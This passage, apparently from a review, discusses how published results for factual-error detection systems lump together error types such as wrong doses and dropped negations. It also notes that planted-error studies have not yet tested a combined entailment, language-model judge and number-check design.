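The published results give a buyer little help in judging whether one of these systems catches wrong doses. The Microsoft service has a detailed list of error types, including wrong times and places, but its detection results combine them all. Ren usefully separates contradictions from unsupported additions, but a wrong dose and a dropped "not" both count as contradictions. For future work, Dixit and Pandey propose a more detailed error analysis with separate labels for misread negations and for faulty comparisons of numbers or dates.

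Separate figures for these errors come from experiments with planted mistakes, such as those by Oksanen and by Khairy and colleagues. Neither tested a system that combines an entailment model, a language-model judge and a number check with a veto.
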